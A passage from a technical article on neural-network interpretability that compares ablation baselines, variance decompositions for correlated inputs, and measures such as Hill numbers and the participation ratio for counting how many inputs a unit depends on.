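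For one input that is rarely active, zero and mean ablation give nearly the same error, but this may not hold when we remove many inputs together. Suppose that an input is 1 on 2% of tokens and 0 otherwise, and has weight 1. Removing it causes a mean squared error in the pre-activation of 0.02 under zero ablation and 0.0196 under mean ablation. If we remove 1,000 such inputs and they are independent, their variances add up to a mean-ablation error of 19.6. Zero ablation also lowers the pre-activation by 20 on average, which adds 20² = 400 to the error and brings it to 419.6. If half the weights are −1 instead, the average shifts cancel and the error is 19.6 under both baselines. Keep-only tests on a neuron remove thousands of inputs at once, so the choice of baseline may affect their results even if it makes little difference for each input alone.

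### Which average to use

The term "mean ablation" doesn't specify which examples to average over. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) computes a separate average for each token position, whereas Mondorf and colleagues use one value for all positions. Suppose an input is 1 in the first half of every text and −1 in the second half. Replacing it with its average at each position changes nothing, so the input counts as part of the bias. Replacing it with its average over all positions, which is 0, removes everything it contributes.

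The mean also depends on the mix of examples. If 90% of the examples in a sentiment task are positive reviews, the average activation of an input that tracks sentiment will lean towards "positive", and mean ablation will insert that signal into every example. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by averaging over equal numbers of examples from each class.

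### When the mean is a value the input never takes

Mean ablation can report a large effect for an input that has none. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

y = x₁²x₂

The square of x₁ is always 1, so y always equals x₂ and x₁ never matters. But the mean of x₁ is 0, and setting x₁ to 0 makes the output 0 on every example, which gives an error of 100% of the variance. Resampling x₁ correctly gives an error of 0, because it only uses values that x₁ actually takes.

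Something similar can happen with a learned feature that is usually off. Suppose a feature is 10 on 2% of tokens and 0 on the rest, and a unit returns 1 when the feature exceeds 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The feature's mean is 0.2, so mean ablation keeps the unit always on, which is wrong on 98% of tokens. Zero ablation keeps it off, which is wrong on only 2%. Zero is the better constant here because it is the feature's usual value.

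*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes choosing the constant that gives the smallest error. For y = x₁²x₂, that constant is 1 or −1, and the error is 0. For ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) with x₁ kept, the best constant is 0.25, as in the table above.

Li and Janson's method replaces an input with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. They prove that this loss is never greater than the loss under zero, mean or resample ablation. A resampled value is a constant on any one draw, so the average loss under resampling is an average of the losses from many constants, and the best constant can't do worse than that average. They attribute all of the extra damage from the other methods to what they call spoofing, in which the replacement value passes misleading information to the rest of the computation. The best constant contains no more information about the example than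 the other replacements do, so a lack of information can't explain the difference.

By the same argument, the error of optimal ablation for a unit with independent inputs is between V and 2V, because resampling gives an error of 2V and no constant gives less than V. If a set's error under optimal ablation is more than 10% of the output's variance, the set leaves more than 5% unexplained and is insufficient at a tolerance of 5%. This inference fails for mean ablation, whose error can be 100% of the variance even when V is 0.

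The drawback is having to find the constant. Li and Janson use gradient descent, because no formula gives it for a component of a large model. The search is much easier for an ordinary neuron, which receives the omitted inputs only through their weighted sum. One can replace that sum with a single number and search for its best value, as if adjusting the bias. A gated unit needs two such numbers. The best value depends on which inputs one keeps, so each candidate set needs its own search. Because the search fits the constant to data, one should measure the final error on fresh examples.

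Optimal ablation always treats an input that supplies a nearly constant value as part of the bias, because replacing that input with a constant has almost no effect.

### Freezing or recomputing the normaliser

Removing components from the residual stream usually changes Z, the normalising divisor for a neuron's weighted sum. One can recompute Z after the ablation or freeze it at its original value.

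Suppose the kept components contribute 6 to a neuron's weighted sum, Z is 3 and the bias is 0, so the pre-activation is 6/3 = 2. The removed components have virtual weights of 0 to this neuron but account for most of the stream's spread. If removing them lowers Z to 1.5, the pre-activation rises to 6/1.5 = 4. With Z frozen, it stays at 2. In a keep-only test that removes most of the components, recomputing Z can make a good set fail just because the scale is wrong.

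Freezing makes the pre-activation a plain weighted sum again, so the identities above apply to it. But the frozen Z still depends on the removed components, so the result computed from the kept set includes some information from them. Freezing is better for finding which components' signals the neuron combines, while recomputing is better for finding what the neuron would do if the removed components were missing.

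### Studies that changed the baseline

The following studies remove attention heads, feed-forward layers or neurons from a model and measure its predictions or its accuracy on a task. They concern circuits, the sets of components responsible for a task, rather than the inputs of a single unit. The effect of the baseline passes through every later layer, so the size of the differences between baselines doesn't show how much the count of a neuron's inputs would differ.

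Miller and colleagues re-examined a circuit that Wang and colleagues had described in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues kept the circuit, replaced everything else with averages over prompts that used three different names, and found that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. This score was systematically lower when Miller and colleagues resampled from such prompts instead of averaging. When they did average, the score rose with the number of prompts. The score also rose substantially when they removed individual connections instead of whole components, and some combinations of choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. They suggest that Wang and colleagues might have found a different circuit if they had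 made different choices.

The compiled model shows how this can affect a comparison between methods. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods against the connections necessary under zero ablation, which they treated as the right answer. All three methods used or approximated resampling, and none fully recovered those connections. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on single connections and tested all three against the connections necessary under resampling. Every method then found exactly those connections.

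Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied the same task in GPT-2 small, where removing the three main heads lowers the preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight known backup heads then perform much of the removed heads' function. They tested whether ablation scores could pick out these eight from the 141 heads other than the main three. They compared removing each head from the intact model with their own method, which measures how much a head's effect grows once the three main heads are removed. The results are AUROC values, so 0.5 is chance.

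| Replacement value | Removing each head from the intact model | Growth in effect once the main heads are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Resampled | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random, with matching mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

The baseline considerably affects the simpler method, but the choice of what to compare matters more. A backup head does little while the main heads are present, so no baseline can fully reveal its role then. The resampled row uses one random draw per head for all prompts, so each head's baseline is effectively a constant taken from real data. Gong and colleagues also froze the divisors in the model's normalisation, which raised their method's score under zero ablation from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups kept about 81% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from roughly zero to below zero. Rescaling had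 therefore been adding noise to the ranking.

In other cases, the choice between zeros and means makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for a set of mathematical word problems. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means. On arithmetic, it fell by 60.2 points with zeros and 55.4 with means. Both differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

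Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments with mean ablation on five models and six tasks. They removed the circuit for each task and measured the loss of accuracy on that task and on the others. For circuits of heads and feed-forward layers, the losses under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits of neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on the method used to find them.

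Their conclusions held under both baselines, but some of the numbers changed. On average across models, removing a task's own neuron circuit lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's circuit under zero ablation, and by 36.1 points more under mean ablation. This difference rose from 19.9 to 32.2 points in Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 43.5 to 44.1 in Qwen3-4B.

By these identities, the two baselines differ by w²μ² for a single input to a linear unit, so they should agree when average activations are close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) provides evidence for this in whole models. It removed the 1% of units most involved in each of many grammatical phenomena and compared the losses of accuracy under both baselines. In the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, average activations were around 0.0001 or less, and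 the correlations between the losses were 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where averages often differ significantly from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Gemma was in between at 0.766. Checking the average activations is therefore an easy way to find out whether the choice of baseline needs much thought, provided one also checks how the shifts add up over all the removed inputs.

Researchers disagree about which baseline is more useful in practice. The study of reasoning models found that several versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so it relied on zero ablation. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the heads when they are removed completely. Arora and colleagues found that the baseline also affects which ranking methods appear to perform well. Several gradient-based methods did well when the replacement values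 came from a contrasting prompt but much worse when the values were zero, while the team's own learned ranking did well in both tests.

Keep-only tests tend to require larger sets under zero ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) cut models down to the components that a task requires, and had to keep more of them under zero ablation than under mean ablation to maintain performance. The paper explains that a component irrelevant to the task may still write a steady signal that later components rely on. Zero ablation removes that signal and gives later components unfamiliar input, while mean ablation preserves it.

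Nur'aini and colleagues show why it helps to run a removal test alongside a keep-only test. They looked for the heads that Llama-3.2-1B uses to classify the sentiment of Indonesian text, and selected about 63 of 512. Keeping only these heads and setting the rest to their means preserved 81% of the model's accuracy, while removing them reduced accuracy by 53%. Random sets of other heads preserved 43% when kept and reduced accuracy by 14% when removed. On Buginese, a related language, random sets preserved 88% of the accuracy when kept, but removing them reduced it by only 1.5%. A high keep-only score on Buginese is therefore weak evidence that the model normally relies on the kept heads. Under zero ablation, the keep-only scores varied more, and some sets scored highly even though removing them had little effect. The selected heads still had the largest average effect when removed, so Nur'aini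 and colleagues treat the removal test as more informative under that baseline.

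## When inputs are correlated

Features in a language model often occur together. For example, a feature that responds to French text and one that responds to the word "le" will usually be active in the same passages, so a unit that receives both gets some of the same information twice. The variance shares and ablation identities described so far hold only for independent inputs. When inputs are correlated, formulas that agree under independence can give very different answers.

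### Overlapping and negative shares

Let x₁ and x₂ be standard normal inputs with a correlation of 0.5, and let

y = x₁ + x₂

The variance of y is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. If we know x₁, our best guess for x₂ is 0.5x₁, so the average output given x₁ is 1.5x₁. This has a variance of 2.25, which makes the first-order index of x₁ 75%. The index of x₂ is also 75%. The two indices add up to 150% because both include the variation that the inputs share.

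The unit only adds its inputs, but the ANOVA recipe still produces an interaction term, y − 1.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ = −0.5(x₁ + x₂), with 25% of the output's variance. For independent inputs, subtracting the first-order indices from 100% gives the same interaction share as the recipe. Here it gives −50%, because the terms are correlated with each other and their variances do not add up to the variance of the output. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) works out this example for any weights and correlation.

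*Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur, 2011) reports the same problem in a simulation of y = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with correlated inputs. The estimated ordinary indices were 0.64 and 0.65 for the inputs and 0.41 for the interaction, which add up to 1.7.

### Duplicate and cancelling inputs

Two extreme cases show how far the counts can diverge. In the first, the unit is again y = x₁ + x₂, but x₂ always equals x₁. In the second, the unit takes a difference:

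y = 100(x₁ − x₂)

where both inputs contain the same signal, with a standard deviation of 1, and each adds its own independent noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The signal cancels, so the output is just amplified noise. Its variance is 100² × 2 × 0.001² = 0.02. All inputs are normal with mean 0, and the percentages are shares of the output's variance.

| | Duplicates | Cancelling inputs |
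|---|---|---|
| Variance of the output | 4 | 0.02 |
| Explained by x₁ alone | 100% | 0.00005% |
| Left unexplained by x₂ alone | 0% | almost 100% |
| Error from mean-ablating x₁ | 25% | about 50,000,000% |
| Error from mean-ablating both | 100% | 100% |
| Inputs needed to predict y within 5% | 1 | 2 |
| Nonzero weights | 2 | 2 |

If a unit computes y = x₁ + x₂ and the two inputs are duplicates, either one predicts the output perfectly, because y = 2x₁ = 2x₂. But mean-ablating x₁ leaves y = x₂, which is half the correct value, so the squared error is 25% of the variance. The gap between prediction and ablation grows with the number of copies. If a unit adds 100 copies of one input, one copy is enough to predict the output, but a keep-only test with mean ablation has to keep 78 copies to bring the error below 5%.

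With cancelling inputs, mean-ablating x₁ leaves only −100x₂. The squared error is then about 10,000, or half a million times the output's variance. Ablating both inputs causes a squared error of only 0.02. Ablating more inputs can therefore cause less error, which never happens in a linear unit with independent inputs.

This can make a search for a small sufficient set return too many inputs. Suppose we add a third, independent input with variance 1, so that y = x₃ + 100(x₁ − x₂). Keeping only x₃ leaves 2% of the variance unexplained, so one input is enough at a tolerance of 5%. But mean-ablating x₁ or x₂ separately causes an error of about 980,000%, against 98% for x₃. A search that ranks inputs by these scores starts with x₁ and x₂, then adds x₃. Dropping any one of the three afterwards would exceed the tolerance, so the search returns all three, even though x₁ and x₂ together contribute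 almost nothing. Trained networks can contain such pairs, as in the newline feature described earlier, whose two sources of information about position nearly cancel.

### Predicting the unit or describing its mechanism

These disagreements come from two different questions. A conditional count asks which inputs predict the unit on real data. An interventional count asks which inputs the unit's mechanism uses, and answers by setting inputs to chosen values. If we know the inputs in a set J, the two approaches replace the output with different averages:

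conditional: E[f(x) | x_J]

interventional: average of f(x_J, x′), where x′ holds the other inputs' values from a separate random example

For independent inputs, the two averages are equal. When the inputs are duplicates and J = {x₁}, the conditional average is 2x₁, because x₂ must equal x₁. The interventional average is x₁, because x₂ comes from an unrelated example and averages 0.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum make the strongest case for the interventional side in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). Suppose a function returns the bit x₁ and does not use x₂, which is a copy of x₁ in the data. When both are 1, the output is 1/2 above its average. Shapley values computed from conditional averages assign 1/4 to each input, so x₂ gets half the credit even though the function does not use it. The interventional version assigns the full 1/2 to x₁ and nothing to x₂. Janzing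 and colleagues argue that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, whatever causal relations hold among the things the inputs represent, so computing the effect of setting the inputs requires no causal model of the outside world. The argument fits a network unit well because the unit's formula is known and a researcher can set any of its inputs.

People often want to know what a system does on the data it actually receives, which favors the conditional approach. A set of inputs that predicts a neuron's value to within 5% on ordinary text is enough to tell when the neuron will fire, even if the neuron computes its value from other inputs. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) cites research on gene expression in patients with a blood cancer, where conditional values identified more of the true variables. Crediting an unused input can also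 be useful. Someone checking a loan model for discrimination may want to know that its decisions correlate with ethnicity, even though the model uses only postcodes. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a dispute over this kind of indirect influence, which some researchers want a method to detect and others consider a paradox.

The main objection to interventional methods is that they test combinations of inputs that never occur. In the cancelling unit, x₁ and x₂ almost never differ by more than 0.005, but mean ablation routinely makes them differ by 1, which produces an output about 700 times its usual standard deviation. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) proves that in a linear model, shuffling one input's values among the examples gives a score proportional to its squared weight times its variance, regardless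 of the correlations between inputs. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) calls methods that shuffle freely flawed because they extrapolate in this way, and proposes alternatives that reduce or eliminate the extrapolation.

The seriousness of the objection depends on the purpose. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) argues that impossible cases, such as teenage grandmothers, may not matter to someone who only wants to reconstruct a model's decision boundary. A single neuron's response to an impossible combination of inputs is still a fact about its formula. But that response is a poor guide to how much the input matters when the network processes text, and later layers may respond erratically to values they never received in training.

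A test restricted to realistic combinations has the same weakness as the conditional approach. When x₁ and x₂ are exact duplicates, the only realistic value for x₁ given x₂ is its current value, so redrawing x₁ changes nothing. The same is true of x₂, so neither input appears to matter. Conditional methods are also harder to apply. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that they require estimates of non-trivial conditional averages, whereas interventional methods can combine values from different examples.

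*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither choice is right in general. The interventional count is the relevant one for a claim that a unit's mechanism is sparse, since redundant inputs alone can make a conditional count small. The conditional count is better for a short description of when the unit fires, but it does not identify a unique set of inputs. If x₁ and x₂ are duplicates, they are equally good answers.

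### Generalised ANOVA

Several methods try to divide the variance among correlated inputs. One keeps the ANOVA decomposition but relaxes its requirements. Chastaing and colleagues, building on work by Stone and Hooker, require each term to be uncorrelated only with terms for smaller subsets of its own inputs. The term for x₁ and x₂ together must be uncorrelated with the term for x₁, but the terms for x₁ and x₂ may be correlated with each other. The index of a set u then includes covariances:

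S_u = [Var(f_u) + Σ Cov(f_u, f_v)] / Var(f)

where the sum covers every set v that neither contains u nor lies inside it. These indices add up to 1, and for independent inputs they equal the ordinary ones. In the simulation that gave a total of 1.7, the correct generalised indices are 0.39 for each input and 0.22 for the interaction. Of each 0.39, 0.25 is the input's own variance and 0.14 comes from its covariance with the other input.

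For a pre-activation z, each term is just an input times its weight, and the index simplifies to

Sᵢ = wᵢ Cov(xᵢ, z) / Var(z)

which takes one pass over the data. It gives each cancelling input a share of 50%. That figure hides the cancellation, so it helps to report the two parts separately, as Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, do. They call the variance part structural and the covariance part correlative. For each cancelling input these are about 10,000 and −10,000, which leaves 0.01, half of the output's variance.

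The index can also be negative. If y = 2x₁ − x₂ and the inputs are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, the shares are 133% and −33%. Owen and Prieur object that an input the function does not use would have a share of 0 and so rank above x₂.

A unique decomposition does not always exist, either. Chastaing and colleagues require the joint density of the inputs to be at least some fixed fraction of what it would be if any two groups of them were independent. Two features that are never active together violate this condition, and so do normally distributed inputs with any correlation. Il Idrissi and colleagues prove uniqueness under milder conditions, which two normally distributed inputs meet unless they are perfectly correlated. Exact duplicates still violate these conditions, because x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 2x₂ are then equal on all the data.

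Computing the terms after a nonlinearity is much harder. No closed formulas exist for dependent inputs, and *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) calls the computation "a difficult and open problem". The paper describes TreeHFD, a recent algorithm that uses ensembles of decision trees to estimate the terms from a data sample.

### Shapley effects

Owen and Prieur recommend Shapley effects, which are never negative and always add up to 1. With v(T) again the share of the variance that the inputs in T explain, Var(E[f | x_T]) / Var(f), the effect of input j is

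φⱼ = (1/n) Σ [v(T with j) − v(T)] / C(n − 1, |T|)

where the sum covers all sets T of the other n − 1 inputs, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of such sets with |T| members. Equivalently, one adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the gain in explained variance when j joins. With two inputs, this reduces to

φ₁ = ½(1 + S₁ − S₂)

For 2x₁ − x₂ with a correlation of 0.8 between the inputs, x₁ alone explains 80% of the variance and x₂ alone explains 20%. The Shapley effects are therefore 80% and 20%, whereas generalised ANOVA gave 133% and −33%.

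These effects answer the conditional question, so an unused input also gets a share of the variance if it is correlated with a used one. If y = x₁ and x₂ has correlation ρ with x₁, Owen and Prieur show that x₂'s share is ρ²/2, which is 40.5% at a correlation of 0.9. In another of their examples, y = 10⁶x₁ + x₂ and x₁ = 10⁶x₂. Each input gets 50%, although mean-ablating x₂ would have no noticeable effect. Owen and Prieur consider this reasonable because y is a function of either input alone, but it would be the wrong answer for someone studying which connections the unit relies on.

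*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) points out another limit: Shapley effects cannot distinguish interaction from dependence. Each input gets 50% whether the two inputs are duplicates, cancel each other, or are independent factors of a product x₁x₂. Yet prediction needs only one input for the duplicates and two for each of the other units. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) discusses two simpler indices that do separate the duplicates from the rest. The full first-order index includes what an input shares with others, and the independent total index excludes it. These are 100% and 0% for each duplicate, but about 0% and 100% for each cancelling input and each factor of the product.

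As with Shapley–Owen effects, an exact calculation is impractical when there are many inputs. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) samples random orders instead, which takes n + 1 evaluations per sample. When inputs are dependent, each step must draw some inputs from their distribution given the values of the others. For a neuron with 33,792 upstream neurons, this would require a good model of how all their activations vary together.

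### Grouping correlated inputs

If inputs are correlated within groups but the groups are independent of each other, the ordinary ANOVA decomposition works for whole groups. A pair of duplicate inputs then counts as one group. In y = x₃ + 100(x₁ − x₂), the group of x₁ and x₂ accounts for 2% of the variance and x₃ for 98%, which avoids the misleading ablation scores.

Chastaing and colleagues then apply generalised ANOVA inside each group. One of their test units is

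y = 5x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₃ + 2x₄

where x₁ is correlated with x₃, and x₂ with x₄. Their settings imply that the first pair accounts for 62% of the variance and the second for 38%. Within the pairs, x₁ gets 41%, x₃ 21%, x₂ 30% and x₄ 8%.

The result is a count of groups, whatever their size, so a unit that depends on one group of 500 neurons would have a count of 1. Grouping also requires inputs that divide cleanly, and the features of a language model may not. If French features correlate with features for accented letters, and those correlate with features for proper names, a strict standard of independence can merge nearly all the features into one group. A looser standard leaves correlations between groups, so the shares overlap again.

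### A predictive count for biological neurons

Neuroscientists usually have recordings of activity without a wiring diagram, so their counts tend to be conditional. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, asked how many other neurons one needs to observe to account for a neuron's activity. Each neuron is either active or silent in a short time window. Lynn's model matches the neuron's average activity and its correlation with each chosen input, and is otherwise as random as possible. This turns out to be an artificial neuron with a logistic output:

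probability that y is active = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)

where σ is the logistic function. The method adds inputs greedily, each time choosing the one that most reduces the model's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the output remains. It stops when the model correctly predicts the neuron's correlations with all the neurons left out, to within two standard deviations of measurement error.

| Recording | Neurons recorded | Median inputs needed | Entropy explained |
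|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse hippocampus | 1,485 | 214 | over 90% |
| Mouse visual cortex, natural images | 11,445 | 108 | 91% |
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 128 | 5 | 62% |

In the hippocampus, randomly chosen inputs explained almost nothing until the model included nearly all of them, but with the greedy choice, the first input explained 17% of the median neuron's entropy and 15 inputs explained half. The count is therefore 15 or 214, depending on whether the model must explain half the entropy or all the correlations. The stopping rule also depends on the precision of the data, because a longer recording would reduce the measurement error, reveal more significant correlations and probably raise the count. The difference between the hippocampus and the visual cortex may therefore partly reflect the recordings.

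None of these numbers is a count of connections. A mouse neuron receives thousands to tens of thousands of synaptic inputs, far more than 108 or 214. Lynn cautions that the weights may reflect chemical signals outside the synapses or shared influences such as unobserved neurons. If two neurons respond to the same place in a maze, the activity of one can predict the activity of the other well even if they aren't connected. The model also uses activity from the same time window, so an "input" can be a neuron that the output neuron drives.

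Redundancy can make the count too small as well. Once the model includes one of two similar neurons, the other adds little and the search may leave it out, even if both are connected to the output neuron. Lynn found that, for most neurons, removing nearly 90% of the inputs loses little information about the neuron's activity. The method also excludes any neuron that is never active in the same window as the output neuron, so it would miss a connection strong enough to silence the output neuron every time.

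## Turning scores into one number, and how the choice changes the answer

Lynn's count for a typical hippocampal neuron was 15 or 214, depending on where the search stopped. Any list of scores leaves the same choice open, along with how much a weak input should add to the total.

### Thresholds, smallest sets and effective numbers

The first step is usually to divide each score by the sum of all the scores, which gives each input a share pᵢ. This only works if no score is negative. For example, the generalised ANOVA shares of 133% and −33% from the previous section give a participation ratio of 0.53, which makes no sense as a number of inputs.

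The simplest count is the number of shares above a threshold, such as 1%. Another method sorts the shares from largest to smallest and counts how many it takes to reach a given total, such as 95%. For variance shares of a linear unit with independent inputs, this count is the size of the smallest set of inputs that leaves at most 5% of the variance unexplained. According to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), Nguyen and Martínez similarly define the effective complexity of an explanation of a model's predictions as the smallest number of important features that keeps the expected loss within a tolerance.

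Effective numbers need no cutoff. The ecologist Mark Hill introduced a whole family of them in 1973 to measure the diversity of a community from each species' share of the individuals. The Hill number of order q is

D_q = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + pₙ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

where the sum covers only nonzero shares. Several familiar counts belong to this family:

| Order q | Formula | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | number of nonzero shares | plain count |
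| 1 (as a limit) | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) | exponential of the entropy |
| 2 | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | participation ratio |
| ∞ | 1 / largest share | Berger–Parker index |

Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) explains that each Hill number is an average of the values 1/pᵢ, weighted by the shares pᵢ. The value 1/pᵢ is the number of inputs there would be if every input had the share pᵢ. The plain count is the arithmetic mean of these values, the exponential of the entropy is the geometric mean, the participation ratio is the harmonic mean, and the Berger–Parker index is the smallest value. A higher order q gives less importance to weak inputs, so the Hill number never rises as q increases. In Leinster's example, there are eight species of great ape, but 99.99% of the individuals are human, so the count is 8 at order 0 and almost exactly 1 at nearly every other order.

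### A unit with a long tail

Suppose a linear unit has 1,001 independent inputs. One accounts for half of the output's variance, and each of the other 1,000 accounts for 0.05%. This is an idealised version of the long tail that *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes for learned features. The value 1/pᵢ is 2 for the strong input and 2,000 for each weak one. The weak inputs together have the same weight as the strong one, so each average is an equal-weight average of 2 and 2,000. The arithmetic mean is 1,001, the geometric mean is 63.2, the harmonic mean is 4.0 and the minimum is 2. The table compares this unit with one that has ten equal inputs.

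| Count | Long-tail unit | Ten equal inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero shares | 1,001 | 10 |
| Exponential of the entropy | 63.2 | 10 |
| Participation ratio | 4.0 | 10 |
| One over the largest share | 2 | 10 |
| Shares above 1% | 1 | 10 |
| Smallest set leaving at most 50% unexplained | 1 | 5 |
| Smallest set leaving at most 10% unexplained | 801 | 9 |

The long-tail unit has the higher count by entropy and the lower one by participation ratio, so there is no general answer to which of these units depends on more inputs. Such reversals are common in ecological data. Leinster cites a survey of marine organisms at 16 sites off Norway, in which the choice of the order q changes which site is more diverse for at least 53 of the 120 pairs.

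The long-tail unit has a participation ratio of 4.0, but its top four inputs explain only 50.15% of its variance. Neuroscientists use the same ratio to measure how many dimensions a neural population's activity occupies. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that when the ratio is N, the N largest components typically explain 70–80% of the variance. This rule works fairly well for a neuron with normally distributed weights and inputs of equal variance. Its participation ratio is about a third of the number of inputs, and the strongest third explains 82% of the variance. The rule fails for the long-tail unit because the thousand weak inputs barely affect the ratio.

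Entropy is more sensitive than the participation ratio to the tail of small scores. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which measures how varied language models' answers are, uses both kinds of count and warns that they can differ when the tail is heavy. Entropy's greater sensitivity helps if the tail is real, but distorts the count if the tail is sampling noise. Suppose that a unit depends on one input, but noise gives each of 10,000 irrelevant inputs a score one ten-thousandth as large. The noise then makes up half of the total, which raises the participation ratio from 1 to 4 and the exponential of the entropy from 1 to 200. Anyone who uses entropy on thousands of estimated scores should therefore screen out the noise first.

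### Which properties a count should have

One natural requirement is that k equal inputs give a count of k. Every Hill number meets it, but the smallest sufficient set and the threshold count don't. With 1,000 equal inputs, the smallest sufficient set has 950 members at a tolerance of 5%, and a threshold of 1% gives a count of 0.

Adding an input with a tiny share should also barely change the count. The plain count fails this requirement because it gives 2 for the earlier unit x₁ + 0.001x₂. The exponential of the entropy gives 1.000015, and the participation ratio gives 1.000002. Leinster shows that all Hill numbers of positive order vary continuously with the shares.

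Threshold counts ignore tiny inputs, but each input's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 at the cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 0.04% to 0.06% reduces the long-tail unit's count from 1,001 to 1. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, consider the plain count completely inappropriate for noisy data, and the threshold count undesirable because it depends so much on the cutoff. Moving part of a stronger input's share to a weaker one, so that the two become more equal, can also lower a threshold count, though it never lowers a Hill number. With a cutoff of 5%, two inputs with shares of 5.5% and 3% add 1 to the count, but if one percentage point moves from the stronger to the weaker, they have 4.5% and 4% and add nothing.

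Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures of sparsity against six requirements, and only the Gini index, which economists use to measure wealth inequality, met them all. It is 0 when all the shares are equal and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything. It doesn't count inputs, because one of the six requirements is that duplicating the whole list should change nothing, so ten equal inputs and a thousand equal inputs both score 0. Similarly, the long-tail unit and a unit that uses one of its two inputs both have an index of 0.50. Another requirement is that adding zeros to the list should increase sparsity, so adding 1,001 inputs with no effect to the long-tail unit's list raises its index to 0.75. The index is therefore safest for comparing units with the same number of inputs.

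Hill numbers ignore inputs with a share of zero. This matters for a neuron in a transformer, where the length of the list depends on what the researcher decides to include. A rival count lacks this property. Horváth and Mendris (2018), in *Counting the Identities of a Quantum State*, object that the participation ratio and exponentiated entropies are not additive. Take one list with two equal inputs and another list with two inputs, only one of which matters. The separate counts are 2 and 1. If we merge the lists so that each accounts for half of the total, the shares are 25%, 25%, 50% and 0%. The participation ratio is then 2.67 and the exponential of the entropy is 2.83, although one might expect 3. Horváth and Mendris propose

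count = Σ min(n pᵢ, 1)

where n is the length of the list. An input with at least an average share counts as 1, and a weaker one counts in proportion to its share. This gives 3 for the merged list. They prove that no other count that is additive and meets their remaining conditions, such as continuity, can be lower.

Their argument is convincing when the problem fixes n, as with a particle on a lattice with a known number of sites. It is less convincing for a network unit, because adding inputs that have no effect raises the count this formula gives. The long-tail unit's count, for example, rises from 501.5 to 1,001 when 1,001 such inputs are added. The additivity condition also assumes that each list's share of the total is proportional to its length, and there is no reason to expect this of, say, a neuron's attention inputs and its inputs from other neurons.

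Converting scores to shares can also distort the count. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calculates entropy, the Gini index and the fraction of the total held by the top few scores. Its scores describe how a learned feature affects each word in the output vocabulary. For the entropy, it converts them to shares with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. A softmax would be a poor choice for counting inputs because it turns a score of 0 into a positive share. If one input has a score of 1 and 1,000 others have a score of 0, the exponential of the entropy is about 1,000. Doubling every score would also change the result. Dividing the original scores by their sum avoids both problems.

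Although the smallest sufficient set depends on a tolerance, a good reason to prefer it to the effective numbers is that it specifies how well one can predict the unit, which none of them does.

The choice may affect the numbers more than the ranking. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) applied 17 evaluation measures to explanations of models that read documents, and found moderate to strong agreement among several of the complexity measures. They compared explanations only after grouping the features into whole words and image patches, because a method that scores coarser features automatically gets a lower complexity. Similarly, two counts of a unit's inputs are comparable only if they use the same kind of input.

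### One unit, many counts

The choice of score can matter even more than the choice of formula. Consider a linear unit with five independent inputs:

y = 10x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 0.1x₄ + x₅

The last three columns give each input's score by weight, by variance and by zero ablation.

| Input | Weight | Mean | Standard deviation | Squared weight | Variance contribution | Zero-ablation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
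| x₁ | 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₄ | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
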